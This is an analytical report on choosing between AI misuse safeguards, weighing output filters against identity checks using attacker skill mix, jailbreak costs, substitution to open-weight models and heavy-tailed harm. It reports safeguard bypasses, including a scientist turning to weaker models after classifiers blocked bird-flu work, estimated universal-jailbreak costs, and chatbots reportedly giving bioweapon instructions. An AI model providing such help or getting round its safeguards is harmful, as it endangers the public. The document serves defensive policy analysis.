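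The number of accounts can understate or overstate the number of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes one account that a reseller used to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a campaign to copy Claude's abilities that used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. OpenAI counts networks instead. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones behind scams, cyberattacks and covert influence operations, but a network could be a handful of people or a government department.

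The biological cases are the most relevant to q. Anthropic published five, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. One scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using Anthropic's weaker models because its classifiers had blocked that kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science.

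The attackers in all five cases are skilled, but Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample. Its filters also mainly target novices seeking known weapons, so the work that gets past them will tend to come from experts. Several of the cases involve state-supported research, which Righetti's model leaves out. A developer worried about state programmes as well as lone attackers should use a higher q than 0.12, though neither source shows how much higher.

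Reports about ChatGPT suggest a different mix. Hundreds of people had asked it how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some received instructions that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. Those users sound more like novices, but most were probably not attackers. Even if the group had included all of the 5.2 people a year implied by Righetti's AI scenario, they would have made up less than 3% of it. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) also notes that OpenAI suspended the accounts without notifying the authorities. That probably made it harder to find out which users were curious and which had begun to gather materials.

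The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* concludes from Anthropic's cases that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. That seems right for misuse in general, and the cyber cases leave little doubt. But a developer can infer very little about q from knowing that some people try, and in biology the intent is still unproven.

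Attackers' skill is becoming harder to judge from their attacks. Anthropic found lone operators running cyber campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier, and concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. In biology, Anthropic warns that sophisticated users can make harmful work look legitimate, while those who openly state a harmful purpose are often less capable. Counting obvious threats will therefore give too low a value for q, and counting suspicious research programmes will probably give too high a value.

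### Evidence that would settle the ranking

Governments probably hold the best evidence on who attempts attacks. Righetti found about eight public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts thought the true figure was above ten a year. A thirtyfold undercount would greatly change the estimate of total risk, but it would leave q unchanged if the hidden cases involved the same mix of people as the public ones. Agencies could therefore help settle the ranking by publishing the proportion of plotters with advanced training, without revealing how many plots they know of.

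Trials could measure how much a model helps each group, but they would have to include experts. The Active Site trial recruited only novices, so it cannot show whether the models of the time helped PhDs more. If a model doubles the PhDs' success rate and affects only STEM graduates besides, the tie occurs when the graduates' success rate rises from 1% to about 3%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,600 graduates for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, ten times as many people as Active Site recruited. Researchers could use fewer by measuring progress on individual steps, but they would have to guess how those steps combine into a finished virus.

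Developers could do the most with records they already have. They could estimate how many people are behind the accounts they ban, and compare records with other companies to avoid counting the same person twice. For each person, they could record apparent training in the subject, skill at evading safeguards, how long the attempt lasted and how far it got. Training and skill at evasion need separate entries because a filter that stops most virologists but few programmers would make any ranking of attackers by degree misleading. Developers would also have to include attempts that their filters blocked, and use disguised tests to estimate how many they missed. Even a rough count could show whether q is nearer 0.2 or 0.9, if it weighted each person by the harm they might have done.

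## How often safeguards are bypassed, and where blocked attackers go

A developer that knows how skilled its attackers are still has to estimate how many will bypass a safeguard and what the blocked ones will do next. The worked example assumes answers to both by using a filter that stops 80% of the harm from novices and 20% of the harm from skilled attackers. Different assumptions about either bypass or substitution can reverse the ranking, even if the estimated share of skilled attackers, q, stays the same.

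### From time spent on jailbreaks to yearly harm

Developers test a filter by paying people to bypass it, and mostly they learn how long that takes. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how to use that time to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a set level. They reason that attackers have limited patience, so a safeguard that slows them down will make some give up before they succeed.

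Experts first estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the expected damage per success (D), and the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, f(t). They also estimate the chance that an attempt lasting a time t succeeds without the AI model, p₀(t), with an unprotected model, p₁(t), and with a safeguarded one, p₂(t).

risk without the model: R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

risk with the safeguarded model: R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

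uplift = R₂ − R₀

(The paper prints p₁ in the first formula. That must be a slip, because the uplift could then never be above zero.)

The safeguard test connects p₁ to p₂. If a novice would make Q dangerous requests a day to an unprotected model, and getting r requests past the safeguard takes E(r) extra days, then

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. Account bans fit into the same formula, because a banned attacker loses time getting a new account. A ban delays the attacker longer when the developer also checks identities.

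Suppose a filter makes novices spend a day on jailbreaks for every day of real work, doubling the time they need.

| Time the novice will spend | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 1% | 15% | 4% |
| 12 months | 4% | 20% | 15% |

With the filter, novices achieve in 6 months what they would have achieved in 3 without it. If 70% of novices would stop after 3 months, 20% after 6 and 10% after 12, their average chance of success is 0.6% without the model, 7.8% with the unprotected model and 2.65% with the filtered model. The filter therefore prevents 72% of the harm that the model adds. If instead 10% would stop after 3 months, 20% after 6 and 70% after 12, the same filter prevents only 42%, although testers would report the same delay.

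Righetti estimates that about 85% of STEM graduates' chance of success comes from people who would persist for six months or more. This lies between the two cases here, since with the unprotected model such people account for 64% of successes in the first case and 98% in the second.

Clymer and colleagues assume that novices cause large-scale harm only through attempts lasting at least two weeks. They assume that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time and independent of one another, and that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. They also assume that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model, and that novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all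 of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

Conservative estimates suit a safety case, where the developer has to show that risk is below a limit, but they are less suitable for a ranking. A developer that cautiously credits the filter with stopping 40% of novice harm, when it actually stops 72%, may choose the wrong safeguard. The fifth assumption also leaves out attackers who go to another model, which makes a safeguard look better than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents the method as one possible path in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The paper calls the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

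### When a safeguard fails suddenly

A safeguard that tested well can suddenly stop working if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on almost any request. Clymer and colleagues simulated this many times, starting misuse attempts at random times and removing the safeguard's protection at a chosen moment. Risk rose quickly and then settled at a higher level, but in the example it took three months to cross the developer's limit. A developer that had committed to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month would therefore have acted in time.

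The simulation assumes that the published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues also warn that a month is too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days of getting help, and they leave that case as an open problem.

In the worked example, short failures have little effect on the ranking. Suppose the skilled share is 0.2 and the filter removes 68 units a year while working and nothing while broken. It would have to be broken for about five months of the year before the identity check became cheaper per unit. A partial weakness that nobody notices could do more damage than a complete failure that the developer repairs in a week.

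### How much bypass reverses the ranking

If the filter stops a fraction x of novice harm and q is 0.2, it removes 80x units of harm from novices and 4 from skilled attackers. The filter costs $10M, so it must remove 40 units to match the identity check's $0.25M per unit. It is therefore less cost-effective than the identity check if it stops less than 45% of novice harm (x = 0.45).

If the 100 units are harm that the model adds, the two groups of novices above fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The filter costs about $0.16M per unit and ranks first with the impatient group, but costs about $0.27M per unit and ranks second with the patient group. To know which safeguard to buy, a developer would therefore need to know both how long jailbreaks take and how long attackers would keep trying.

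The point at which the two safeguards tie changes if attackers also get past the identity check, for instance with borrowed accounts. If the check stopped only 40% of harm instead of 60%, it would cost $0.375M per unit, and the filter would still rank above it as long as the filter stopped at least 28% of novice harm. The threshold is higher when the safeguards are ranked by net benefit. If each unit is valued at $0.4M and the identity check stops 60% of harm, the filter ranks below the check once it stops less than about 54% of novice harm.

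### What it costs to defeat real safeguards

Safeguards on current models differ greatly in strength. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models against misuse in fields including chemical, biological and cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026). It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field, would cost an attacker $58 for the weakest model and under $300 for the next weakest. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

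Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. Such a person could easily afford $58, but $14,000 would take almost half of the largest budget. FAR.AI stresses, however, that its figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices. Novices without those tools might have to spend more, or might pay nothing if someone else posts a working jailbreak. Experts did better than the low-effort attacker behind the headline figures, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. FAR.AI also describes the test as a floor, so a model that passed it could still have weaknesses.

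These costs can't be converted directly into a percentage of harm stopped, but they suggest that "an output filter" is too broad a category to rank. The filter in the worked example might stop 80% of novice harm on one developer's model and almost none on another's, at about the same yearly cost.

The large gap between models also makes substitution plausible, since an attacker blocked by one model may find another much easier to bypass. FAR.AI thinks most attackers would try several models before giving up, but has no data on how many do.

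### When blocked attackers use another model

At a skilled share of 0.5, the filter removes 50 units at $0.20M each and the identity check removes 60 at $0.25M each. Suppose that 80% of the harm either safeguard blocks in one group happens anyway through another model, in addition to any substitution already included in the original percentages.

| Blocked harm that moves elsewhere | Filter: units removed | Filter: cost per unit | Identity check: units removed | Identity check: cost per unit |
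|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $0.20M | 60 | $0.25M |
| 80% of novices' | 18 | $0.56M | 36 | $0.42M |
| 80% of skilled attackers' | 42 | $0.24M | 36 | $0.42M |
| 80% of both groups' | 10 | $1.00M | 12 | $1.25M |

Novices account for 40 of the filter's 50 units of blocked harm, so the filter can lose its lead if novices move elsewhere. The identity check loses less in that case because only half of its units come from novices and the rest come from skilled attackers. The two safeguards tie when half of the novices' blocked harm moves elsewhere and none of the skilled attackers' does. If only skilled attackers move, the filter's lead grows.

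If 80% of the blocked harm moves elsewhere in both groups, each safeguard's cost per unit of harm prevented rises fivefold, but their ranking doesn't change. The increase can still make both not worth buying. If preventing a unit of harm is worth $0.4M, both safeguards are worth their cost when no harm moves, but neither is when 80% does.

A developer that wants to avoid liability for its own model could count all blocked harm as removed, since it has no legal responsibility for what attackers do with a competitor's product. By that count, the filter still costs $0.20M per unit. A regulator who counts victims would put the cost at $0.56M per unit if 80% of the novices' blocked harm moved elsewhere, and would prefer the identity check. Unlike developers, regulators can also require every company to install the safeguard, which leaves attackers fewer places to go.

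An analyst can add substitution to the model of Clymer and colleagues by giving attackers the success curve of the best available alternative. Suppose a somewhat weaker, unprotected model gives the novices in the earlier example a 2% chance of success after three months, 8% after six and 14% after twelve. Novices who would stop at three or six months do better with that model than with the filtered one, while those who would last a year do slightly better by looking for jailbreaks in the filtered one. For the impatient group, average success rises from 2.65% with the filter alone to 4.5% with the alternative available, so 36% of the harm that the filter blocks happens anyway. The figure is only 16% for the patient group, who are harder to block but less likely to switch models.

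### How soon another model will do

Attackers can always turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Monitoring and account bans do not work on a private copy. Open-weight models are generally weaker than the best proprietary ones, and how long they take to catch up affects how much protection a safeguard on a proprietary model can provide.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate of how far open-weight models lag proprietary ones, counting back to the first day a public proprietary model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6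 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models on cyberattacks at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) reached a similar figure in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the strongest open-weight model. The gap can look wider on particular tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and an American government testing centre, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest frontier models.

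A few months' difference in when an open-weight model catches up is enough to change the ranking. Suppose the developer's model stays in service for a year, q is 0.5, and 80% of novices' blocked harm moves to an open-weight model as soon as one catches up, while skilled attackers stay where they are.

| Time until an open-weight model catches up | Filter: cost per unit | Identity check: cost per unit |
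|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.38M | $0.36M |
| 4.5 months | $0.33M | $0.33M |
| 7 months | $0.27M | $0.30M |

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best model run from about 3 to 10 months, a range that allows either safeguard to rank first. None of the estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber tests to other fields. The lag may also be the wrong measure. If last year's open-weight model is already good enough for what a novice wants to do, blocked novices can switch to it the day the filter goes live. If only the newest models can help, a safeguard on them gives others several months to prepare.

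Price and safeguards are unlikely to keep attackers away from open-weight models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with two older proprietary models, compared with an estimated $46 and $1.19 with two open-weight ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but AISI also reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. These findings show that blocked attackers could turn to open-weight models, but not how many do, or whether novices or skilled attackers are more likely to.

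### What hijackers did after airports installed metal detectors

Airport screening is probably the best-studied case of blocked attackers changing their methods. American airports introduced metal detectors and baggage inspection for all passengers in early 1973. Landes (1977), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, estimated that screening had increased security costs by $194M by the end of 1976, or between $3.24M and $9.25M for each hijacking deterred. This cost per unit of risk removed leaves out the time and inconvenience to honest passengers and counts only hijackings, two gaps that are familiar from AI safeguards.

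Other attacks appear to have increased. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but led to more hostage-taking of other kinds. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review that combined five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per period studied, while other attacks such as bombings and assassinations rose by about 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant. If screening prevented no attacks overall, Landes's cost per hijacking deterred is a poor measure of its value for money.

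However, these studies counted attacks, and a bombing and a hijacking can do very different amounts of harm. Four of the five used no data from after 1988. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, who reviewed the studies in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

Screening also seems to have affected some groups more than others. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed hijacking attempts worldwide, with especially complete data on 828 attempts before 1986. Metal detectors and law enforcement at checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall. But when the researchers separated hijackers by motive, the measures they studied significantly reduced only hijackings by people without a terrorist purpose. This is evidence against the idea that terrorists gave up hijacking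 for other methods, although there may have been too few terrorist hijackings to detect a fall. For AI safeguards, the finding supports estimating effects separately for different attackers, as the worked example does. It doesn't show that terrorists resemble skilled users of AI, because motive and skill are different.

Dugan and colleagues also found that hijackings became more frequent after a run of successful ones. That casts doubt on the assumption that a published jailbreak would leave the number of attacks unchanged. If a successful attack with an AI model inspired imitators, a developer might have less time than the three months in Clymer and colleagues' simulation.

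Attackers can probably switch between AI models more easily than hijackers could switch to other kinds of attack. Someone who gave up hijacking for bombing needed different materials and skills, and might not have achieved the same aim. An attacker blocked by a filter on one company's model can often ask another company's model the same questions.

### Measuring substitution

Researchers could measure substitution in a trial with harmless tasks that require similar skills. One group would use an unprotected model, a second would use the same model behind a filter, and a third would have the filtered model and be free to use any other. If A, B and C are the success rates of the three groups in that order, then

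share of blocked success that moves elsewhere = (C − B) ÷ (A − B)

For the impatient novices in the earlier example, this gives (4.5 − 2.65) ÷ (7.8 − 2.65), or 36%. With success rates as low as these, a real trial would need thousands of participants. The trial might also overstate substitution, because participants would be told that they may use other models and wouldn't have to think of it themselves.

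A developer could study where real attackers go when blocked by tightening a filter on a date known only to a few other companies, which would count similar requests to their own models before and after that date. If the developer tightened the filter in some countries first, the remaining countries would serve as a comparison group. An increase at the other companies would give a minimum estimate of how much misuse moved to other models, because nobody can count the requests of an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately. Companies that host open-weight models for customers could supply some of the missing data, and investigators could supply a little more by recording which models a suspect tried and in what order.

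Whichever method they use, researchers would need separate results for novices and skilled attackers. At a skilled share of 0.5, if none of the skilled attackers' blocked harm moves elsewhere, the identity check ranks first once more than 50% of the novices' blocked harm moves elsewhere. If 40% of the skilled attackers' blocked harm also moves elsewhere, the threshold for novices rises to 70%.

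## How much of the expected harm lies in the worst events

The last factor in Murray and colleagues' risk equation is harm per success, which the worked example has mostly treated as a single average. But disasters of the same kind can differ in size by a factor of thousands or more. If a few account for most of the expected harm, a safeguard that stops only those few may prevent more expected harm than one that stops two events in five. An analyst who has never seen a large event could easily rank the two safeguards in the wrong order.

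### When the largest 1% outweigh the rest

Harm is *heavy-tailed* when the chance of an event falls only slowly as its size grows. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and without it the mean would fall to about 3 million.

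The simplest model of such harm is the Pareto distribution, in which m is the size of the smallest event and α is the *tail index*:

chance that an event exceeds x = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m

average event = m × α/(α − 1), if α is above 1

share of expected harm from the largest fraction p of events = p^(1 − 1/α), if α is above 1

A lower tail index α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, doubling the size halves the chance that an event exceeds it, so events between $1B and $2B add as much to the average as events between $1M and $2M. Sizes can double without limit, and each doubling adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite for any α below 1.

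Suppose a developer can buy one of two safeguards at the same price. The broad one stops 40% of misuse events of every size. The narrow one stops only the largest 1%, perhaps by blocking help with a few especially dangerous techniques. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Tail index (α) | Average event, as a multiple of the smallest | Expected harm removed: broad safeguard | Expected harm removed: narrow safeguard |
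|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 40% | 66% |
| 1.25 | 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 40% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 10% |

The narrow safeguard ranks first if the index is below about 1.25, and the broad one does if it is higher.

The index could also change the choice between the filter and the identity check. Suppose skilled attackers cause the largest 1% of events and novices cause the rest. Skilled attackers' share of the expected harm, q, is then 0.22 at an index of 1.5 and 0.66 at 1.1. If the total harm is held at 100 units worth $0.4M each, the filter nets $16.8M at an index of 1.5 and $6.2M at 1.1, while the identity check nets $9M at both. The better choice switches from the filter to the identity check when the index falls below about 1.15, so people who agree on which attackers cause which events could still disagree about which safeguard to choose.

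Past averages are a poor guide to harm like this. A record of 100 events has a 37% chance of containing none from the largest 1%. If the index is 1.1, the average harm in a record without these events will typically be about a third of the true average or less, and the narrow safeguard will look worthless because it would have stopped none of the events recorded. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

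### Estimates from terrorism and epidemics

The closest evidence on the tail index for AI misuse comes from other disasters. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. Even so, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of an attack at least that large happening somewhere during those years.

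They report a *density exponent* of 2.4, which describes how quickly attacks become rarer as their size increases. The table above uses the tail index, which describes how quickly the chance of exceeding a given size falls as that size increases. The tail index is always lower by one, so here it is 1.4. Reading 2.4 as the tail index would make the tail look far too thin. Other subsets of the data give different values.

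| Attacks | Density exponent | Tail index | Share of expected deaths from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 deaths | 2.4 | 1.4 | 27% |
| Same database, counting from 4 or 5 deaths | 2.21 | 1.21 | 45% |
| Mainly international attacks, before 1998 | 1.93 | 0.93 | Average is infinite |
| A second database, at least 39 deaths | 2.91 | 1.91 | 11% |

The last column follows from the Pareto formula and counts only attacks above each cutoff. If AI misuse resembled terrorism, the broad safeguard would rank first under the main estimate, but starting the tail at 4 or 5 deaths instead of 10 would put the narrow safeguard first. Even with 994 attacks, the main estimate has a standard error of 0.1, so it doesn't rule out an index below 1.25.

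Epidemics seem to have heavier tails. Cirillo and Taleb report the inverse of the index as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, based on about 25 epidemics, which makes the index about 0.6, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found an index of 0.71 for epidemics between 1600 and 1945, but they measured deaths per year as a share of world population, so the two figures estimate slightly different things.

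Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and doubted that they show a Pareto tail. A Pareto tail should give roughly the same estimated index at every cutoff, but the estimate rose from 0.34 for epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people to 0.45 for those that killed more than about 360,000, and it exceeded 1 at the highest cutoffs. Corral then simulated data from a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve and the average is always finite. The index rose in the same way for the simulated epidemics, and the tests that Cirillo and Taleb used could not distinguish them from the real ones. Clauset and Woodard could not rule out a log-normal tail for terrorism either.

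The expected harm depends heavily on the choice of curve. Corral estimated the expected death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 past epidemics that large killed 21 million people on average. The log-normal curve gives an expected toll of about 109 million, and a Pareto curve with an index below 1 gives an infinite one.

More data would improve the estimate only slowly, because the standard error of an estimated index is at least roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events and a true index of 1.25, the 95% range would run from about 0.76 to 1.74, so the narrow safeguard might remove anywhere from 14% to almost all of the expected harm. Telling an index of 1.4 from the break-even value of 1.25 would take about 335 large events.

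### Whether an unknown tail defeats cost-benefit analysis

Climate economists have argued about what to do when nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities of extreme outcomes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2008) showed that uncertainty about a model's parameters fattens the tail of its predictions, even after the analyst has learned from the data.

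Extreme results are more probable when the spread of a bell curve has to be estimated, because the true spread might be much larger than the data suggest. If an analyst knows the average and the spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. The chance rises to about 1 in 3,700 if the analyst knows the average but must estimate the spread from ten observations, starting from a standard neutral prior, and measures the five standard deviations with that estimate. More observations make the tail thinner, but it always stays thicker than the bell curve's.

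In Weitzman's model, the growth of consumption is uncertain, and people's losses rise so steeply as consumption approaches zero that the expected loss has no upper limit. This result is called the *dismal theorem*. If it applied to AI misuse, the benefit of almost any safeguard against catastrophe would far exceed its cost, and calculating net benefit would be pointless.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distribution, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to cap the possible loss. Cirillo and Taleb do this for epidemics, since no disease can kill more people than are alive. With that cap, the expected toll of an epidemic is finite, at 7 million deaths, compared with an average of 4.9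 million in the historical record.

A defender of Weitzman can answer that the cap on losses then determines the result. Suppose the smallest event costs $10 million and the tail index is 0.6. The average event costs about $6.3 billion if losses are capped at $10 trillion, and about $15.8 billion if they are capped at $100 trillion. Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards in total would therefore need to know the size of the worst possible catastrophe. At an index of 1.5, the average is about $30 million with either cap.

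The ranking is much less sensitive to the limit. At an index of 0.6, the narrow safeguard removes 95% of expected harm with the lower limit and 98% with the higher one, so it easily beats the broad safeguard either way. Lowering the limit moves the break-even index only from 1.25 to 1.23.

An infinite expected loss would also give infinite value to any safeguard that stops a fixed share of the worst events, whether half of them or one in a thousand, and to asteroid defence. It therefore can't be a reason to buy one of these instead of another. The developer can still compare safeguards aimed at the same catastrophes by the shares they stop. If one stops 50% of the largest events and another stops 10%, the first removes five times as much harm wherever the limit lies. Weitzman's argument is stronger when only one of the safeguards stops any of the largest events, as in a choice between the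 narrow safeguard and one that stops only small frauds.

### Three ways to measure the remaining risk

A regulator may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about average harm. It could rank safeguards by the chance that an event exceeds some threshold, or by the average of the worst cases, which financial analysts call *expected shortfall*. These measures can rank safeguards differently even when everyone accepts the same distribution. The table assumes an index of 1.5 and a smallest event of $10M, and counts a stopped event as zero harm.

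| Measure | Broad safeguard | Narrow safeguard | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per event | $18M | $23.5M | Broad |
| Chance of exceeding $50M | 5.4% | 7.9% | Broad |
| Chance of exceeding $500M | 0.17% | 0% | Narrow |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | $157M | $106M | Narrow |

The narrow safeguard prevents every event above about $215M, so it does best on measures that cover only the far tail. The two safeguards tie at a threshold of about $117M, and a supplier could pick a higher or lower one to suit its product. With a threshold of $500M, a safeguard also gets no credit for shrinking a $10B disaster to $600M.

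The average of the worst cases does count that improvement, but it depends heavily on the tail index. At an index of 1.1, the broad safeguard's figure would rise from $157M to more than $1B, and at 1 or below it would be infinite. The chance of exceeding a threshold is always finite. Clauset and Woodard's rival curves give chances of an attack as large as those of September 11 that differ by a factor of about three, whereas Corral's curves for epidemics give averages that differ without limit. With a tail this uncertain, a regulator could reasonably fix several thresholds before anyone tests the safeguards, then publish the chance of exceeding each. A risk-neutral developer would still choose by expected harm, and the thresholds would show how much of that figure comes from events nobody has seen.

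### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers faced a similar problem with terrorism after 2001. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the American government copy its approach to terrorism insurance for AI. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which shares extreme losses between insurers and the government, the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario each year and asks insurers how much they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240B.

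Almost all sizeable insurers have to take part, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs $4M to $7M a year, less than the illustrative filter would cost a single developer. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would draw on insurers' skill in estimating losses, which ordinary war games lack. They also argue that it would prompt people to think of countermeasures, even if the estimates were rough. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, so the exercise might have to expand well beyond its present form.

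The insurers estimate the loss from a scenario but not its probability, which is the main gap for ranking safeguards. Ten years of scenarios would give ten possible losses but no tail index. Insurers also have reasons to be wary of AI, and EconoFact notes that they often lack reliable data for predicting large AI-related losses. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That would reduce exaggerated fears, but if the harm is heavy-tailed, it could also exclude the scenarios that matter most and favour broad safeguards in the ranking.

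The Treasury could make the exercise more useful by asking for the loss from the same attack at several scales, with and without a particular safeguard. Security experts could then estimate how likely each version is. Their probabilities would be uncertain, but others could at least dispute them one scenario at a time.

### What could narrow the estimate

Historians could improve the record of past epidemics. Corral found ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people but were missing from the data, which contain only one epidemic between 735 and 1485. But a complete list would consist of natural epidemics, many of them from before modern medicine.

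Smaller events are more common. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) found that small and large attacks fit a single distribution, and Clauset and Woodard (2014), in their *Rejoinder*, suggest that the frequency of much less severe attacks may therefore give accurate estimates for large ones. This works only if the same process produces both, so thousands of AI-assisted frauds would provide little information about an engineered pandemic. Attacks with unconventional weapons have heavier tails than attacks with guns, knives or explosives, so analysts should probably estimate a separate tail index for each pathway to harm.

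Simulation can partly make up for missing historical data. *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* uses models of how diseases spread to estimate a 2% to 3% yearly chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19. The accuracy of such models depends on their assumptions, but researchers can test some of those separately.

The most useful evidence may be about what stops an event from growing. Corral describes a simple model in which an outbreak stays small if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case infects more than one, the outbreak either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until something stops it. If people respond to a large outbreak by bringing the number down to about one, the sizes of large epidemics follow a power law with an index of 0.5. Evidence on how quickly health authorities could contain an engineered virus might therefore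 improve estimates of the tail more than another century of records would. For cyberattacks, the equivalent evidence is how many organisations rely on the same cloud provider and how long it would take to restore service. The Treasury's 2026 scenario assumes service would be restored within a week.

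## Which uncertainties cancel when two safeguards are compared

An analyst who can't estimate a pathway's harm to within a factor of a hundred may still be able to compare two safeguards against it, because an error that inflates both safeguards' estimates by the same proportion doesn't change which is higher. Some risk modellers therefore tell readers to rely on their comparisons but not their totals, though this advice is right only for some inputs.

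### The variance of a difference

If A and B are the estimated units of risk that two safeguards remove, s is the standard deviation of each estimate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

variance of (A − B) = s(A)² + s(B)² − 2 × ρ × s(A) × s(B)

If both standard deviations are 30 and the correlation is 0.95, the variance of the difference is 900 + 900 − 1,710 = 90, so its standard deviation is only 9.5. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed errors and a lead of 10 units, which is the identity check's lead over the filter when the skilled share (q) is 0.5.

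| Correlation of the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that a 10-unit lead is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 13.4 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 4.2 | 99% |

If the correlation between the two estimates is below 0.5, their difference is less certain than either estimate. When the correlation is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the uncertainty in the difference, and few people could judge whether it is 0.9 or 0.99. Analysts do better to identify the inputs the safeguards share and calculate the correlation by simulation.

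Even when the estimates for two safeguards are perfectly correlated, the difference between them remains uncertain if one estimate is more sensitive to the shared uncertainty than the other. For example, if the estimates have standard deviations of 30 and 10, their difference has a standard deviation of 20.

### Total harm drops out of the ranking but not the choice

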